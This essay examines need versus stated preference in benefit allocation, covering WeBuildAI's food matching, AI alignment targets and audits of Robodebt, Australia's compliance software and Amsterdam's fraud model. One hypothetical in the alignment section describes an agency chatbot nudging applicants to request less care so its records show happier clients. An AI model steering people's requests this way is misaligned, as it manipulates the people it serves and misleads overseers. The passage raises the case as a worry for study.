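412 Food Rescue, the Pittsburgh charity in *WeBuildAI*, collects surplus food from shops and matches each load with an organisation such as a shelter or food pantry, where volunteers deliver it. Staff used to make every match themselves, and one person sometimes made more than 100 in a day. At the time, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to send more food to needier places without making volunteers drive much further.

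Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 23 participants: staff, donors, volunteers and people from the receiving organisations. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients, which differed in travel time, local poverty, income, access to fresh food, number of clients and recent donations. The researchers fitted a small model to each person's answers to predict how that person would choose. Most participants also wrote their own points table, and those who finished the process picked whichever represented them better, the fitted model or their table.

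For each new donation, every person's model ranks all possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks B, C, A, then B wins with 3 points, A has 2 and C has 1. The charity's dispatcher sees the top twelve organisations and makes the final choice.

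Participants chose how much each group's votes should count, and on average gave staff 46% of the total, receiving organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since there were only three staff members, each had about five times as much influence as someone from a receiving organisation. People who eat the food had no vote. The researchers explained that these people knew little about how the food arrived and that the charity had no contact details for them, and hoped to include them in later work.

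*WeBuildAI* tested the system on 1,760 past donations. The half of organisations that received the least would have got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. Food would have gone to poorer areas, and the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Need and distance did not conflict as expected, perhaps because staff had been calling the organisations they remembered out of habit. The test could not show whether the organisations the system chose would have accepted the food, or whether anyone would have eaten better.

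The study also suggests that people do not always have a settled view before they are asked. One staff member favoured poor areas in her points table, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and put travel time first. She chose the model based on her comparisons. She also praised the decision to keep a human dispatcher, who might know things that were not inputs to the algorithm, such as that somebody at one organisation loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

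*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can hold back distributive justice. A parent who ranks five schools cannot use the ranking to say that all five are underfunded. Similarly, participants could vote on where a load of bread should go, but not on whether hungry people in Pittsburgh should have to depend on surplus bread.

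### What alignment researchers think an AI should aim for

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend or as those systems should, have similarly debated what a system should aim for. Gabriel compares six possible aims, mainly for an AI that serves one person.

| Target | What the AI would do | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it | It may take the words too literally |
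| Expressed intentions | What the person means | The person may be misinformed or mean harm |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests | People make choices that harm them, and get used to having little |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Someone has to correct the preferences, and informed people can still want bad things |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for the person | Something can be in a person's interest without being the right thing to do |
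| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines that | People disagree about morality |

The first four are versions of what a person wants. Well-being is close to need, and Gabriel describes it partly as fulfilling human needs. He favours values, according to *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024). *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that people have to agree on the principles, or some will impose their views on others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough.

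Unlike Gabriel's assistant, an allocator serves many people whose interests conflict. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) offers an approach that fits an allocator better, in which an AI should follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. On this view, a language model acting as the woman's assistant could properly help her argue for 30 hours, while the same model working for the agency could properly recommend 22.

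They treat people's stated preferences as information about what matters, not as the thing to maximise. The 0.8 rule treats a request the same way. They also point out that a common method of training language models, which combines many people's ratings of the models' answers, is in effect a Borda vote. In some cases they would give more weight to the people a decision could harm most, partly because those people often know more about the harm. *WeBuildAI*'s participants did nearly the opposite when they gave staff almost half the votes.

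Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect largely self-interested parties to agree on standards because all of them stand to gain. But a person who needs 40 hours of care a week has little to bargain with. A negotiated agreement that reflected bargaining power could leave her with less than a formula would, so need probably has to limit what the parties may agree to.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises a different worry, that preferences form partly during the interaction itself, so an AI may have shaped the requests it fulfills. Suppose an agency's chatbot mentions in every conversation that most applicants manage on ten hours of care. Applicants would ask for less, the agency could satisfy more requests, and its records would show happier clients even though their needs had not fallen.

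Other researchers want AI to aim at needs directly. Human and Watkins begin with the idea that serving human needs seems a worthy and perhaps achievable goal for AI, then consider the ethical and practical difficulties. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* on their article "Needs-aware artificial intelligence" describes the current concept of need as a limit on what AI can become. The American home care formulas support this, since the states would still have had to choose a definition of need even with a more powerful model.

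### The argument applied to each decision

**Eligibility.** The argument for putting computed need first is strong when an agency decides who qualifies. Asking for home care should not be enough, because a place given to one person is unavailable to others. But asking can be evidence of need. The Indonesian families who made the trip to apply were poorer than others with similar assets. A score close to the cutoff is weak evidence of whether someone qualifies. If scoring errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the agency knows nothing else, an applicant who scores one point below the cutoff has about a 31% chance of truly belonging above it. The agency should review such applicants again before turning them away. It should also offer help to people who qualify but never asked, who are free to refuse it.

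**Amount.** A score and a request can both measure how much help a person needs, so some version of the weighting rule applies. But a request may be most useful for showing how far it differs from the score. If both were unbiased and their errors were independent, with standard deviations of 2 hours for the score and 4 for the request, they would differ by 10 hours or more in only about one case in 40. When someone with a score of 20 asks for 30, it is more likely that the record is missing something or that she is exaggerating. A second interview could find out which, but simply awarding her the 22 hours the weighting rule gives would not.

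The argument for overriding a stated want is weakest when it concerns the form of help. People should normally get the form they choose if it meets their need at a similar cost to the alternatives. Mexican families who would choose cash and Indian families who would choose grain both have a good claim to get it. But the form of help can also affect other people, as when food deliveries lower prices in a remote village. The agency then has a reason to depart from families' choices even if it doesn't know better than they do what is good for them.

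Need should usually decide who is served first, since a person who wants a home very badly may have a safer place to sleep than someone who has stopped hoping for one. Letting people pay to move up the queue is hardest to defend for expensive essentials, because a low offer is often a sign of poverty. But a person's wants can be a good reason to move them down the list. If a man would rather wait a year for a flat near his job, and the agency lets him keep his place, someone else can take an earlier vacancy.

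## How these systems fail and how audits test them

A man who would rather wait a year for a flat near his job keeps his place on the housing list only if someone records his choice and the software treats it as the agency intended. If a clerk codes his answer as a refusal, or an old line of code removes anyone who declines an offer, he drops off the list and may not find out for months. Audits are meant to catch such mistakes by testing whether a system measures, decides and distributes as it should.

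### Seven failures and their tests

| Failure | Test that would find it | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Compare scores with a separate measure of need | An American hospital model predicted cost and underrated Black patients' illness |
| Faulty code | Recompute cases whose correct result is known | Arkansas's software miscoded cerebral palsy |
| Missing inputs | Reassess a sample without seeing the earlier result | Australian officials often learned of job seekers' difficulties only at a late interview |
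| Cutoff moved to fit a budget | Track changes in the cutoff against spending | Missouri raised its home care cutoff from 21 to 24 to save money |
| Outdated law | Check each rule in the software against the current statute | Australian software kept cancelling benefits automatically after Parliament made cancellation optional |
| Unequal error | Compare mistakes between groups | VI-SPDAT scores in Utah apparently understated the risk to people of colour |
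| Insufficient help | Follow people up after the award | Australia's unemployment payment is below an estimated poverty line |

Each test catches one kind of failure and misses most others. Recomputing cases would have caught the error in Arkansas but not the one in the hospital, where the software calculated what its designers had asked for. It would also have missed the problem in Idaho, which came from the records the designers discarded before they fitted the model. An auditor who entered the same answers into Idaho's budget tool would have got the same budget.

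A random sample can also miss a rare fault. If a coding error affects 1% of cases, an auditor who recomputes 100 random cases has about a 63% chance of finding it, and needs about 300 for a 95% chance. The Arkansas error affected people with one diagnosis, so recomputing a case for every diagnosis would probably have found it faster.

The second assessor has to work without the first one's notes to find missing inputs, because she will tend to copy any notes she sees. She also needs some open questions of her own, since two assessors with the same questionnaire will leave out the same things.

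Budget pressure is harder to test for, because an agency with less money may have to raise its cutoff. An auditor can compare the dates of each change with the dates of budget decisions and check whether applicants' needs changed at the same time. If they didn't, the budget is the most likely explanation.

A system can apply every rule correctly and still leave people without enough. In 2025 the ordinary Australian unemployment payment was at most A$836.50 a fortnight, while researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Checking the calculations would not reveal that gap, so someone also has to ask recipients what they went without.

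### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used automation to take money back from welfare recipients. Like software that allocates benefits, it had to calculate how much each person was due, but it did so for benefits already paid. It relied heavily on "income averaging", which divides a person's income for a longer period evenly among the fortnights in that period.

Averaging misstates the income of anyone with irregular work. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing for the other half and claims A$600 a fortnight in benefits. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. She is entitled to the full A$600 because she has no income while claiming. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, which cuts her calculated entitlement to A$150. The software would then calculate a debt of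 A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or A$5,850 in total, although her payslips would show that she owes nothing.

People had to prove that they had not misstated their income, sometimes as far back as 2010–11. The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for repayment, according to *Accountability and justice*.

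The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging until November 2019. It settled a class action in 2020, reduced the debts to zero and apologised. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, reports the commission's main findings, which were that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the law on how to calculate income. Commissioner Catherine Holmes also found that officials had engaged in "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis.

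Automation made the errors worse because nobody checked them. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase. But a human check would have helped little if the official had applied the same averaging rule. Several outside bodies, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, could have challenged the rule itself, but Holmes found that none of them hindered the scheme.

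The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Two were about automated decisions, and according to the Ombudsman, the aged care department later failed to follow them. The commission asked the government to consider bringing explanations, review rights and published rules into one consistent legal framework. It also asked the government to consider having an audit body examine fairness, bias and ease of use as well as technical workings.

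Some of the other recommendations would have stopped Robodebt earlier. Officials should get legal advice on the whole data exchange between the benefits agency and the tax office, and document the assumptions behind promised savings. They should consult frontline staff before introducing a programme, and generally should not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it. These precautions would cost less than a new audit body, and they apply before the software has harmed anyone.

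### When "must" became "may"

In 2025 the Ombudsman investigated another automated system that had broken the law, the Targeted Compliance Framework. It penalises unemployed people who miss compulsory tasks such as job applications and appointments. People who collect enough demerits enter a "Penalty Zone", where a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs them one week's payment and a second costs them two weeks'. After a third, the payment stops, and they have to reapply and wait four weeks.

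Until April 2022, the law required an official who found no reasonable excuse to reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament changed "must" to "may", so an official who found no reasonable excuse now also had to decide whether a penalty was the right response. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon might deserve to keep the payment.

Nobody changed the software, so when officials recorded that a person had no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment at once, without anyone considering the second question. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the government unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. An official took part in every decision, so a rule that required only human involvement would not have prevented the cancellations.

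The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the error to a series of assumptions. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) believed the amendment would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, and its lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia, which pays the benefits, asked about the removal of "must" and described a meeting as "critically important", but then accepted DEWR's view that nothing needed to change.

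Both agencies ran quality checks that could not catch the mistake. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but those rules were out of date. Services Australia checked individual decisions for legal errors while assuming that automatic cancellation was lawful. Checking a larger sample in the same ways would not have helped, but an auditor could have found the mistake by comparing one cancelled payment with the current statute.

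Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft legal advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until July. The Ombudsman was unsure whether it should have stopped in September, when the lawyers had only raised a risk, but thought it should have acted well before July. By waiting, the department left job seekers to bear that risk. Many of them had no other income, so continuing the cancellations risked far more harm than suspending the penalty for a few months would have.

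The law also required DEWR's secretary to make a "digital protections framework" covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, bias, privacy and accessibility. More than three years later, the framework still did not exist. The secretary had postponed it to keep it consistent with the government's wider response to the failure of Robodebt, which left people without the framework's protections.

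In 2020 DEWR's technical staff found another software error, which kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone too long. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the whole system in 2025 and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. The Ombudsman recommended that cancellations under the amended provision stay paused until the agencies had fixed the errors, and that both continually check that the system complies with the law.

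### Repaying people and looking further back

A follow-up report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), examined how DEWR compensated people. The department paid only those it judged would have kept their benefits if an official had considered the second question. By 1 December 2025, it had paid 604 people a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each.

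DEWR took this approach because the compensation scheme it used covers actual losses, and some people might have lost their payments lawfully. But nobody had asked recipients for their side at the time. Up to three years later, DEWR was reconstructing a decision that no official had made, and people who disagreed had to find old evidence. Its letters did not tell them when or why their payments had been cancelled. The Ombudsman called the approach unfair, which seems right given that the agencies had caused both the error and the delay.

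First Nations people made up 16% of the people using the employment service but 46% of those whose payments were unlawfully cancelled, which makes them about four and a half times as likely as other users to have a payment cancelled this way. The faulty step can't explain the difference, because the software automatically cancelled payments for everyone who reached it. An auditor would have to examine the earlier steps, where people received demerits and officials decided whose excuses to accept. That could reveal bias, or show that the tasks were harder to complete in remote places with few jobs and little transport.

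The records from those earlier stages were sparse. Private employment companies set most people's tasks and were supposed to record anything that made the tasks difficult. Services Australia then assessed whether the person could manage them. From July to September 2024, 61% of its findings that someone could not manage their tasks relied on newly disclosed information. The Ombudsman observed that the result depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves to an official they had never met. Someone ashamed of being homeless might have kept quiet about it and been assessed as able to comply.

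In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it. The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026) reports that the government set aside A$44 million to fix the system, largely to pay for human decision-makers. These decision-makers will need better records as well as the power to decide.

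### Amsterdam drops its fraud model

Amsterdam thoroughly tested its Smart Check model and then decided not to adopt it. The model scored welfare applications to pick out those an investigator should examine for mistakes or fraud. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Other governments have made much less effort to test their models. Rotterdam told the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

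Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use gender or ethnic background, but other facts could stand in for them. The model learned from past investigations to predict what earlier caseworkers would have considered worth investigating. The city admitted that "worth investigating" was open to interpretation.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares several ways of measuring the first version's fairness.

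| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. If the true rate of problems differs between groups, reducing the gap on one measure will generally widen it on another. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged across groups, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That was a reasonable choice, since an investigation can require people to hand over bank statements or admit an inspector to their homes.

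The city first ran the model on real applications from 2021 and 2022. Investigators checked the flagged ones but took no action against anyone. People with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. The designers then gave more weight in the training data to problem cases among Western applicants and to problem-free cases among non-Western ones. Most of that gap disappeared on the same test. Full-time parents, whom the model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared worse after the change.

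From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding real problems. The city shelved it in November.

Part of the poor performance probably came from setting the cutoff too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of welfare recipients. A higher cutoff could have reduced the number of investigations. The reversed bias was harder to explain. Because the model had replaced caseworkers for those three months, the pilot could not show whether they would have done better.

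The audit worked because Amsterdam had said what it wanted from the model, tested it in real conditions and was willing to stop. A bias check on old data alone would have approved the model. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, says the city also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project. The city went ahead with the pilot despite their objections, and later dropped the model because of its test results. The city did not test whether needless investigations led people in need to give up their applications.

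### Inferring values from a ranking

Amsterdam's officials stated which kind of fairness they preferred. Most agencies never state whose welfare they put first, and their rankings don't show this directly. An agency may rank a family first because that family would gain more than others, or because the agency gives more weight to that family's gains. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) presents a method for telling these two reasons apart.

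In a hypothetical programme, household A ranks above household B. Each household's priority is its gain from the programme multiplied by a welfare weight, which is how much the programme values a gain of a given size to that household.

| A's gain | B's gain | What ranking A first implies |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $30 | A's weight is at least three times B's |
| $20 | $20 | A's weight is at least equal to B's |
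| $30 | $10 | A's weight is at least one-third of B's |

In the last row, A could come first even if the programme valued A's welfare less than B's. This comparison gives only a lower limit on A's weight relative to B's, but others can narrow the range. Suppose another household like B would gain $20, and the programme ranks it above A. Then 30 times A's weight is no more than 20 times B's, so A's weight is at most two-thirds of B's. Households like A may still rank high overall because the programme helps them so much.

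The full method allows for several kinds of gain. The value of helping household i is

wᵢ × (α + β₁g₁ᵢ + β₂g₂ᵢ + …),

where wᵢ is its welfare weight, each g is its gain in one outcome, such as consumption or health, and each β is the importance of that outcome. The constant α is the value of giving the grant whatever it achieves. Researchers estimate the gains, preferably from a randomised trial. They then search for the weights that make the programme's actual ranking most likely, allowing for some random error.

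Björkegren and his co-authors applied this to PROGRESA, a Mexican cash programme that began in 1997 and ranked households with a poverty score. The government had randomly chosen which of 506 villages would start first, so the researchers could estimate who gained most, as measured by consumption, children's sick days and missed school days.

With other characteristics held constant, Indigenous households' fitted priority in the ranking was about 1.8 times that of other households. But they also gained more from the grants. After accounting for this, the researchers found that the ranking implied a welfare weight about 16% lower for Indigenous households, with a plausible range of 4% to 20% lower. If the programme had valued everyone's gains equally, it would have ranked Indigenous households even higher.

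The finding that Indigenous households had a lower weight is less certain than the finding that their larger gains explain much of their priority. The implied weight became slightly positive when the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of on a logarithmic scale, and also when they used only the list of who was eligible instead of the full ranking. The government revised the score in 2003, and the new version implied a weight about 6% higher for Indigenous households, close to the preference Mexican residents stated in a 2023 survey.

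Officials may not have intended the values that a score implies. PROGRESA's designers built their score to predict poverty before anyone had measured the programme's effects, and they may never have considered how much different groups would gain. The calculation shows which values the score implied in practice, and the designers could then decide whether to change it.

The method can also test whether officials trusted households to decide what they need. Parents can spend a grant on more food now or on things that keep their children healthy or in school. If officials trusted those choices, they would value giving parents the money but would not put extra weight on particular purchases. The researchers strongly rejected this hypothesis for PROGRESA, mainly because the ranking implied a higher value on consumption than households seemed to place on it. Programme documents stressed health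 and schooling, but those outcomes accounted for less than 1% of the estimated value of the grants. However, the estimated weights on them were imprecise, and a count of sick days can't capture everything officials hoped for.

To separate gains from weights, the researchers also had to assume that some characteristics, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, affect how much a household gains but are not a reason to favour it. If officials did care about those characteristics, the estimates could be wrong. Home care agencies would face a more basic problem, because few have a trial that shows what an extra hour of care achieves.

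### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act classes a model as high-risk if a public authority uses it to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The developer will have to manage the model's risks, check the training data for gaps and bias, keep technical records and logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The agency that uses the model will have to monitor how it performs, inform the people it affects and assign trained people to oversee it. Before first using the model, the agency will also have to assess its effects on fundamental rights.

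These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for benefit systems as 2 December 2027. The amendments also widen the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias. This should make tests like Amsterdam's easier, because an agency can compare errors by nationality only if it may use data on nationality.

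The Act probably would not cover many of the simplest allocation systems. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so a European points table like New Jersey's could be exempt from these duties even if it affected applicants in the same way as a fitted model.

For the models it covers, the Act addresses faulty code and unequal error fairly directly, and it addresses wrong targets and missing inputs through its rules on data. It does not specifically require an agency to compare its cutoffs with its budget or to check old rules against new benefits law. It also does not require anyone to find out whether an award met the person's need or whether the agency recorded what the person wanted.

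Australia still appears to have a plan but no general law on automated decisions. The government accepted the Robodebt recommendations on automation at least in principle, but committed only to "considering" an audit body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. Independent MP Kate Chaney wrote in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (April 2026) that nothing had changed since the Royal Commission. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* has since reported that the Attorney-General will lead the work on new rules. Agencies must still obey the statutes behind each programme, which is why the benefit cancellations were unlawful even without a law on automation. But this protects people little when the statute requires officials to follow the formula, as the Ombudsman's aged care report showed in October.

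The framework the Royal Commission proposed would cover several of the seven failures. If agencies published their rules, outside experts could recompute cases, compare the rules with the statute and notice when a cutoff moved. An audit body could test for bias. But experts can't tell from a published formula which inputs are missing, and the recommendations on automation don't call for following up with people or recording what they want. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Terry Carney argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of harm. Pressure to save money is an obvious candidate, since Holmes described public servants obliging ministers "on a quest for savings".

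A small audit could check the two things that both laws leave out. An auditor could draw 200 recent files at random and note whether each records what the applicant asked for and, if the award was different, why. Three months later she could phone the same 200 people and ask whether they were eating, washing and sleeping safely, and whether the file had recorded their request correctly. If all of them answered, the result would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish an agency that leaves one recipient in ten without adequate help from one that leaves half.
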